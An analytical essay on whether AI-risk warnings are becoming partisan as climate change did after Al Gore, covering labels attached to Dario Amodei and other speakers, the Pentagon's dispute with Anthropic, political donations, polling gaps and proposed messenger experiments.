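Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and won a Nobel prize in physics the next year. The press usually calls him a "godfather of AI", which is not a partisan label. There are some grounds for calling him left-wing, since he has recommended a universal basic income and appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025. Bengio is harder to place politically. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that about 30 governments support. In July 2023, he and Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as the senior Republican.

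Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Opponents call him a "doomer", a label that describes his forecast rather than his party. His readers overlap with supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and includes AI safety among its causes. Opponents increasingly use the movement's name as a political label.

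Sanders, Hawley and Steve Bannon already had political labels when they began speaking about AI. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats and calls himself a democratic socialist, wants a halt to new data centres and treats AI as part of his long-running criticism of billionaires. Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, attacks AI companies over jobs and harm to children. Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, attacks them on his *War Room* programme. When Hawley or Bannon warns about AI, Republican listeners hear a call for caution from their own side, which was rare on climate change.

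Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025, days after his election, that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and the new Pope thought AI was bringing another. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, had already called him a Marxist over social media posts about Trump and immigration, not over AI. Conservative Catholics tended to find Pope Francis less credible when he took up climate change, and they could react to Leo the same way if the American parties divide over AI.

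### Two company heads with similar warnings

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has given warnings much like Amodei's. He told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Curi and Caputo note that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all called for slower AI development.

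Altman and Amodei had also opposed Trump. Altman wrote in 2016 that Trump was chilling to watch for anyone who knew the history of Germany in the 1930s. Amodei wrote in 2018 that Trump was "a serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law", The Information reported. Amodei endorsed Kamala Harris before the 2024 election and, in a Facebook post he later deleted, compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. But Altman later gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration and joined him at the White House the next day to announce a huge data-centre project.

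The two men's warnings are so similar that Amodei's politics and his company's quarrels with the administration must be much of the reason Trump's allies treat him as the face of "doomerism".

### Why critics call Anthropic left-wing

The $174 million in the *Examiner*'s headline is what Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors together gave to Democrats over several elections. It is weak evidence about Amodei himself, because it combines many people's money, and investors can back an AI company for reasons unrelated to their party. Amodei gave $5,000 to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign while still working at OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

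Effective altruism is another ground for the charge. In September 2026 a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House, and Curi and Caputo obtained it. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animal welfare. He named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. The memo also mentions abortion and veganism but does not tie them directly to Amodei. Effective altruists' views on shrimp are not evidence about the dangers of AI, just as the igloo Inhofe's family built was not evidence about the climate.

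Anthropic disputes that it is connected to effective altruism. Dario Amodei has said he is not an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei has said she does not identify with the term. But the company does have links to the movement, since her husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. Some Democrats also criticise the movement. One donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

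Critics also accuse Anthropic of making "woke AI", meaning models that favour left-wing views. Amodei answered this and other criticism from the administration in October 2025 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI should above all help people, for instance through medical breakthroughs. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he cited studies in which Anthropic's models were not "uniquely politically biased". He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, only after legislators exempted all but the biggest developers.

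Publicly agreeing with Vance was an attempt at a consensus cue, but it did not stop the attacks. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off new calls for regulation, Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The conservative site Townhall published an article by Bolt (2026) headlined *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI*.

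### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The harshest labels came out of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

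Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the administration calls him the Secretary of War), told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave them three days to accept his terms. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

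The next afternoon Trump wrote on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

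Republicans who read these posts learned that the president regarded Anthropic as an enemy on the left. But people outside the left also oppose mass surveillance. The court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* show that the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, a group of Catholic theologians and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

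Amodei also thought the dispute was politically motivated. In a leaked memo reportedly sent to staff on the day of the posts, he wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden from its users. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying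 "we are very close here".

The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

The Pentagon's case does not depend on Anthropic's politics. As Lin summarised it in the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department, not a private company, must decide which uses of its AI tools are safe. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to that, whatever the supplier's politics. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted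 that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said Lin had underrated the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the claim that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

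Lin's decision remained in effect because it concerned the other law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whichever side wins, the dispute has shown that a company that sells to the government can endanger its contracts by speaking out. Michael's memo justifying the designation lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised its risk level. Scientists like Hinton and Bengio don't face this threat because they have no military contracts.

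### Where the political money went

AI companies and their executives spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes on opposing sides. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation. Amodei donated to Public First, which favours stricter rules.

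Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, a non-profit with ties to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic (2026) says nobody may use its donations to influence an election. A gift for policy work can still free other money for campaigns.

The table lists some of the money that is relevant to the charge of partisanship. The figures come from Anthropic, the *Examiner*, the AI news site Transformer and the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

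| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | More than $2 million |
| Anthropic employees | Mallory McMorrow, Democrat, Michigan | $63,000 |
| Anthropic employees | Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat, Michigan | $28,600 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Scott Wiener, Democrat, California | $93,000 |
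| 16 OpenAI employees | Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | $86,000 |

Anthropic's corporate money went to a group that works with both parties, but its employees' gifts to candidates in the table all went to Democrats. OpenAI employees' gifts did too, even though OpenAI's president was funding the other side of the fight over regulation. This suggests that a Democratic lean is common among people who work at AI companies, not just at Anthropic. Some of the giving was probably motivated by AI policy rather than party. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees seemed to favour candidates such as Bores and Wiener, who wanted stricter rules than their rivals.

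The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, which Bores lost. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42 per cent of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries. Democratic voters there could not have used party labels to decide what to think about AI regulation, because every candidate was a Democrat.

Critics of money in politics see little difference between the two sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and others as "Big AI", and puts their combined gifts to political groups before the midterms at more than $180 million. Trump's allies call Anthropic left-wing, but others attack it as one more powerful corporation. A Democrat who dislikes big technology companies may therefore trust Amodei no more than a Republican does.

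### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 Amodei faced an accusation that had little to do with party politics. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and reported that some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). She also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI and had described in a 2024 essay a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources.

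Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Opponents fear that a series of such decisions, each sensible in itself, could leave people with no real control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

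Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguished that from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they used slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

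The remarks Mills quotes are on the record, but most are about particular uses of AI. She notes that Amodei also expects people to keep many decisions for themselves, including some that AI would make better. Her account of what employees believe relies on unnamed sources. Amodei's reply still leaves a difficulty, because life-critical decisions are a large part of what governments, hospitals and armies do, and it is unclear how many of them AI could make before people would say it was governing.

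Both sides also had commercial interests. Wang and Altman compete with Anthropic, which had gone public the week before. Its shares fell below their initial price on the day of Amodei's reply, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

This sort of criticism could hurt Amodei in both parties. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible 2028 presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents", an argument a conservative preacher could also make. Company heads are also easier to accuse of hypocrisy than Gore was. His critics had to look up his electricity bill, but Amodei and Altman openly sell the technology they warn about.

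### Agreement across party lines

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Other signatories included Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

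The statement was a consensus cue of the kind that did not widen the partisan gap in Merkley and Stecula's experiment. It has so many signers that it would remain credible if one withdrew, unlike the Pelosi and Gingrich advertisement. Signing also required little, since it committed nobody to a tax, a regulator or a particular bill, and most of the prominent political signers no longer held office.

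Members of Congress take a greater risk when they put their names to a bill. These three, from the autumn of 2025, each had a lead sponsor from both parties in the Senate:

| Bill | What it would do | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make developers submit advanced AI for government testing before release | Richard Blumenthal | Josh Hawley |
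| AI LEAD Act | Let people sue developers over harm from AI products | Dick Durbin | Josh Hawley |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make companies report layoffs caused by AI | Mark Warner | Josh Hawley |

Hawley is the Republican on all three, so this cooperation could be fragile. But other Republicans are also willing to regulate AI companies. Katie Britt of Alabama joined him and several Democrats on a bill to keep AI companions away from children. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI.

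Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern, even as Trump's allies attack its best-known advocate. It may not stay bipartisan. The Senate voted 95 to 0 on the terms of a climate treaty in 1997, but the parties later divided over climate change.

### A film with many speakers

The nearest equivalent to *An Inconvenient Truth* is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Like Gore's film, it premiered at the Sundance festival, in January 2026, and it reached American cinemas that March. Roher, who won an Academy Award for a film about the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny, appears as an anxious father-to-be who wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews people who disagree with each other, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Yudkowsky.

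The main character of Gore's film was a former Democratic candidate. Roher is the main character of his own film and has never run for office, so viewers can follow the argument without first deciding what they think of a politician. His film also gives them no single person to associate with the issue, which may make its message harder to remember and to attack.

News coverage probably matters more than any film, as it did with Gore. He featured in more than half of Fox's climate stories in 2007, but nobody seems to have published a similar count of who appears in stories about AI risk. Such a count would show whether Amodei is as prominent to the public as he is to Trump's advisers. It would need to separate stories in which he warns about AI from stories in which others attack him, because a Republican viewer could learn his name from either.

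## Whether party cues move opinion on AI, and what carries over from Gore

Democrats now see AI as a more urgent danger than Republicans do, but majorities in both parties want the government to regulate it. Few experiments have tested whether a speaker's party affects these views. Most lessons from Gore's case for people who warn about AI therefore depend on how closely their circumstances resemble his.

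### How far apart the parties are

In late September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults whether AI was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said too quickly. This 22-point gap is close to the 25-point gap between the parties in March 2006 over whether the effects of global warming had begun. But fewer than half of Republicans said in 2006 that those effects had begun, while a majority now say AI is developing too quickly.

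On other questions about AI, the gap runs from 1 point to 24. The table draws on two Pew Research Center surveys, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It also draws on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a Fox News voter survey (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of likely voters. The figures on reviewing models come from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, as reported in the Star-Telegram.

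| Subject | View | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Concern | AI will affect the country negatively | Annenberg, early 2026 | 45 | 38 | 7 |
| Concern | AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Concern | The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
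| Rules | Protecting the public interest should come first | Fox News, May 2026 | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| Rules | Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Rules | The government should formally review advanced models before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Trust | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | Pew, February 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 |
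| Trust | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew, February 2026 | 65 | 53 | 12 |

The parties disagree most about how urgent the danger is. YouGov's wording explains part of this, because its figure leaves out Republicans who think the risks are only fairly serious. In a 2025 poll, 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

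Democrats and Republicans agree more about what the government should do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of both think it has done too little to regulate AI, and Gallup found that most Americans favour regulation and independent testing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was very or extremely important, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on this. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about harm to the environment.

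### How the gap opened

Tech Brew (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI. Between 2023 and 2025 the Republican figure fell by 9 points and the Democratic figure rose by 5, which closed the gap. Despite these shifts, the figure for the whole public barely changed. It was 52 per cent in 2023, 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

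Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Republican officials favoured regulation less than Democratic ones both times. So Republican politicians were already less supportive of regulation when Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters.

In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, Democrats were the more doubtful, at 74 per cent to Republicans' 61 per cent. Much of this change is ordinary party loyalty, since Biden was president in 2024 and Trump in 2026.

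Loyalty to a president explains less about trust in companies. The parties were only a point apart on this in 2024, and since then distrust has fallen by 7 points among Republicans and risen by 6 among Democrats. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a daily survey that has found more support for AI development among Republicans than among Democrats since December 2024, the month after Trump's election. It suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their party is in power.

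Trump's attack on Anthropic cannot explain these changes, because Pew finished its interviews on 23 February 2026, four days before Trump called Anthropic a radical left company. Only 6 per cent of Americans used Anthropic's Claude at the time, compared with 44 per cent who used ChatGPT.

If one person has divided the public over AI, it is more likely to be Trump than Amodei. Democrats may have grown more suspicious of AI because a president they dislike promotes it, which would be the effect attributed to Gore with the parties reversed. The polls are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it, because fears about jobs were also growing.

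Many Republicans have not yet learned or adopted Trump's position. In *Trump and AI*, 77 per cent of them approved of his performance as president but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, while 42 per cent were unsure. Trump has publicly opposed slowing AI down, yet 28 per cent of Republicans thought he put safety ahead of innovation and another 30 per cent did not know. As more of them learn where he stands, the partisan gap could widen without any Democrat becoming closely associated with AI risk.

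### What experiments on AI have tested

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, has come closest to testing party cues on AI. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 people how a candidate's position on AI would affect their vote. They randomly varied the candidate's party and position. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state regulation of AI, or speed up permits for power plants that supply data centres.

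Trump and Harris voters both preferred candidates who supported AI liability. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters on both sides turned against Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation of AI, which was Trump's policy, but Republican voters in strongly Democratic states favoured such candidates.

So neither Trump's support nor a Republican label made this policy popular with Republicans in the most Republican states. But the experiment measured how a position on AI changes people's view of a politician, so it didn't directly test a messenger effect, in which a politician changes people's view of AI.

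Toscano and Stone also asked people whether they agreed with statements about AI, without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 per cent agreed with Hawley that AI works against working people. Agreement was 38 per cent for Altman's hopes for scientific progress, 35 per cent for Sacks's call to cut red tape, and lowest, at 32 per cent, for the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral duty. The statements are too different for these figures to be used to compare the speakers. If a second group had seen the same statements with the names attached, the difference in agreement between the groups would have measured each speaker's effect, and the researchers could have reported it by party.

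*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment that did name parties. Participants learned about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, then answered questions about AI regulation. The experiment linked a party to the misuse of AI, whereas Gore's case concerns a party's link to a warning. It is still relevant that, in a group of 1,477 people who liked Republicans much better than Democrats, 41 per cent agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately.

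Other experiments change the message or the policy and leave out the speaker's party. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave one group articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the design of regulation, partly to see whether people on the left favour government rules more than people on the right. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about the risk that AI destroys humanity. The audience's median estimate of that risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed most. But everyone heard the same talk, they had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

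Evidence from trade policy, another technical subject, suggests that party cues could change public support for AI rules. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support was significantly lower among people who read that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

Researchers could test directly whether the messenger matters for AI by randomly assigning people to five groups. Four would read the same warning, attributed to Amodei, Hawley, Hinton or nobody, and the fifth would read nothing. If about half of Republicans accept the warning, researchers would need about 1,100 Republicans in each group, or 5,500 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two groups. The climate experiments often had fewer than 200.

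### Which of Gore's circumstances apply to AI

No single person dominates discussion of AI risk as Gore dominated climate news in 2007. This could change, because Trump's allies are trying to put Amodei in that position. But the change would probably take years of news coverage, and almost every voter already knew Gore's name when he started.

None of the best-known scientists or company heads who warn about AI has run for president. Sanders, who also warns about it, sought the Democratic nomination in 2016 and 2020, so Republicans could react to him much as they did to Gore. His warnings are less likely to make the issue partisan while Hawley and Bannon, on the right, are giving warnings too.

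Democrats sent a clear message on climate change, while Republicans sent a confused one. Both parties are divided on AI, and one of the clearest cues comes from President Trump, a Republican who opposes a slowdown. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws. The Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill in their state.

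Voters don't see AI as either party's issue. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. An NBC News poll in March, reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), had similar results, and a Republican pollster who worked on it called the issue "up for grabs". In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead.

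Almost half the country already disliked Gore when his film came out. Hinton and Bengio were little known outside computer science before they began giving warnings, so they didn't have this problem. Company heads have a similar problem to Gore's because about six in ten people in each party distrusted AI companies in 2024. That distrust has since grown among Democrats and eased among Republicans, so a company head may now find Democrats harder to persuade.

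Republicans' support depends on the remedy. Most favor reviewing AI models before release and making companies pay for harm to children. Working with other countries is more divisive. In a Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate AI regulation internationally, while six in ten Republicans said it should act alone.

Proposals for a slowdown also raise concerns about falling behind China. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of people in a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Yet in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the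 lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats. The wording of the question clearly matters, and a campaign for a slowdown should expect opponents to choose wording that favours their side.

Amodei's situation most resembles Gore's in that opponents benefit from focusing the debate on one person. Unlike Gore, Amodei has commercial rivals as well as political opponents, and those rivals gain customers if people distrust him.

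### Whether avoiding polarisation is worth the cost

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, argue that bipartisan cooperation on AI may break down unless people work to preserve it. They surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Lawmakers from both parties could work together partly because neither party had a settled position and both listened to nonpartisan experts. Supporters could also present a bill as part of a less divisive policy area, such as insurance.

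Jacobson and colleagues list four things that can make AI partisan: how people define the problem, which policies they propose, who takes part in the debate and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. Only the third is about speakers. The researchers think academics can keep both parties' support, while technology executives and civil rights groups may provoke one party. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, so the case studies are probably the better evidence.

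According to the AI Impacts history of environmentalism, environmentalists made no serious effort to find a Republican of Gore's stature. A similar lesson for AI would be to recruit prominent people from both parties before either has settled its position.

Other research suggests that the parties may divide over jobs and regulation whoever gives the warnings about AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People's beliefs about who would win and lose economically from AI already tended to match their politics, and the researchers thought politicians could easily exploit this.

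Some polarisation may also be worth accepting in return for attention. In Merkley and Stecula's climate figures, more newspaper coverage went with less Republican scepticism, even if Democrats featured in a somewhat larger share of it. One party can also pass laws alone. Democrats passed a major climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, although a Republican Congress cut back much of it in 2025.

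Public attention probably helps AI campaigners less than it helped Gore, because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. Campaigners now need laws, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which usually means votes from both parties. A famous but divisive speaker would therefore do them more harm than one did the climate movement in 2006. That could change if one party won enough power to pass laws alone, or if voters stopped paying attention.

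### Choosing speakers and answering labels

Even the best-supported lessons for AI come from experiments on other subjects.

Campbell and Kay's work on solution aversion suggests that what a speaker asks for may matter more than who the speaker is. The evidence is moderate, because they found a large effect but did not vary the speaker. It is easier to argue for testing and liability to Republicans than for an international agreement. Someone who believes only an international agreement would work cannot honestly leave it out, but could ask a Republican known for being tough on China to make the case.

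Republicans are also likely to respond better to a Republican than to a Democrat. The climate experiments by Benegal and Scruggs and by Bolsen and colleagues provide moderate evidence for this, though both had small Republican samples. When the aim is to pass a particular law, a joint appeal by supporters from both parties is safer, because Democrats may turn against a policy that only Republicans recommend. Merkley and Stecula's consensus cue provides moderate evidence for joint appeals. A large group should also be safer than a pair, but the evidence is weak because it comes mainly from what happened to Gingrich.

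Scientists without a party label are most useful while the parties still broadly agree. In Guisinger and Saunders' experiment, such experts persuaded Republicans on trade, where the partisan gaps were 5 or 6 points, but not on cap and trade. The gaps on AI rules in the table are between 6 and 12 points, so Hinton and Bengio may still have a good chance of persuading Republicans to support them. The evidence that they can persuade Republicans is moderate for rules but weak for the urgency of the danger, where the gaps are already above 20 points.

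A speaker whom opponents have labelled does not need to stop speaking publicly. The experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues is strong evidence that a disliked politician can persuade people who hear a full argument. It is only moderate evidence that the same is true for AI, and weak evidence that it is true for short news clips. A labelled speaker should therefore prefer long interviews and public testimony to short clips.

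Replying to every label may keep attention on the speaker, as it did with Gore's electricity bill. Opponents would have less to attack if the speaker made one clear correction and someone else, ideally from the party using the label, then returned to the subject of AI. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on a few cases and nobody knows how those disputes would have gone if the speakers had stayed quiet.

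### Figures to watch

Several figures could show early that AI is following the same path as climate change:

| Figure | Latest reading | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who say AI is developing too quickly | 54% | A fall of at least 7 points while Democrats hold steady |
| Republicans who support formal review before release | 64% | A fall of at least 9 points |
| Republicans unsure about Trump's AI policy | 42% | A sharp fall, with approval rising |
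| Adults who trust neither party more on AI | 39% | A sharp fall, with one party gaining most of the trust |
| Share of AI risk stories that feature one person | No known count | A share near Gore's 57% on Fox in 2007 |

In the first two rows, a fall smaller than the one shown could easily be due to chance, assuming that each party makes up about 40 per cent of a poll's sample. As with climate change, it also matters which party's opinion moves.

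A fall in worry among Republicans would still not show whom they were reacting to. Pollsters could learn more by asking how closely people follow AI news and whether they recognise speakers such as Amodei and Hinton. If worry fell among Republicans who recognised Amodei and stayed the same among other Republicans, a messenger effect would be one possible explanation. But those who recognised him would probably also have heard more of Trump's views, so only an experiment could separate Trump's influence from Amodei's.
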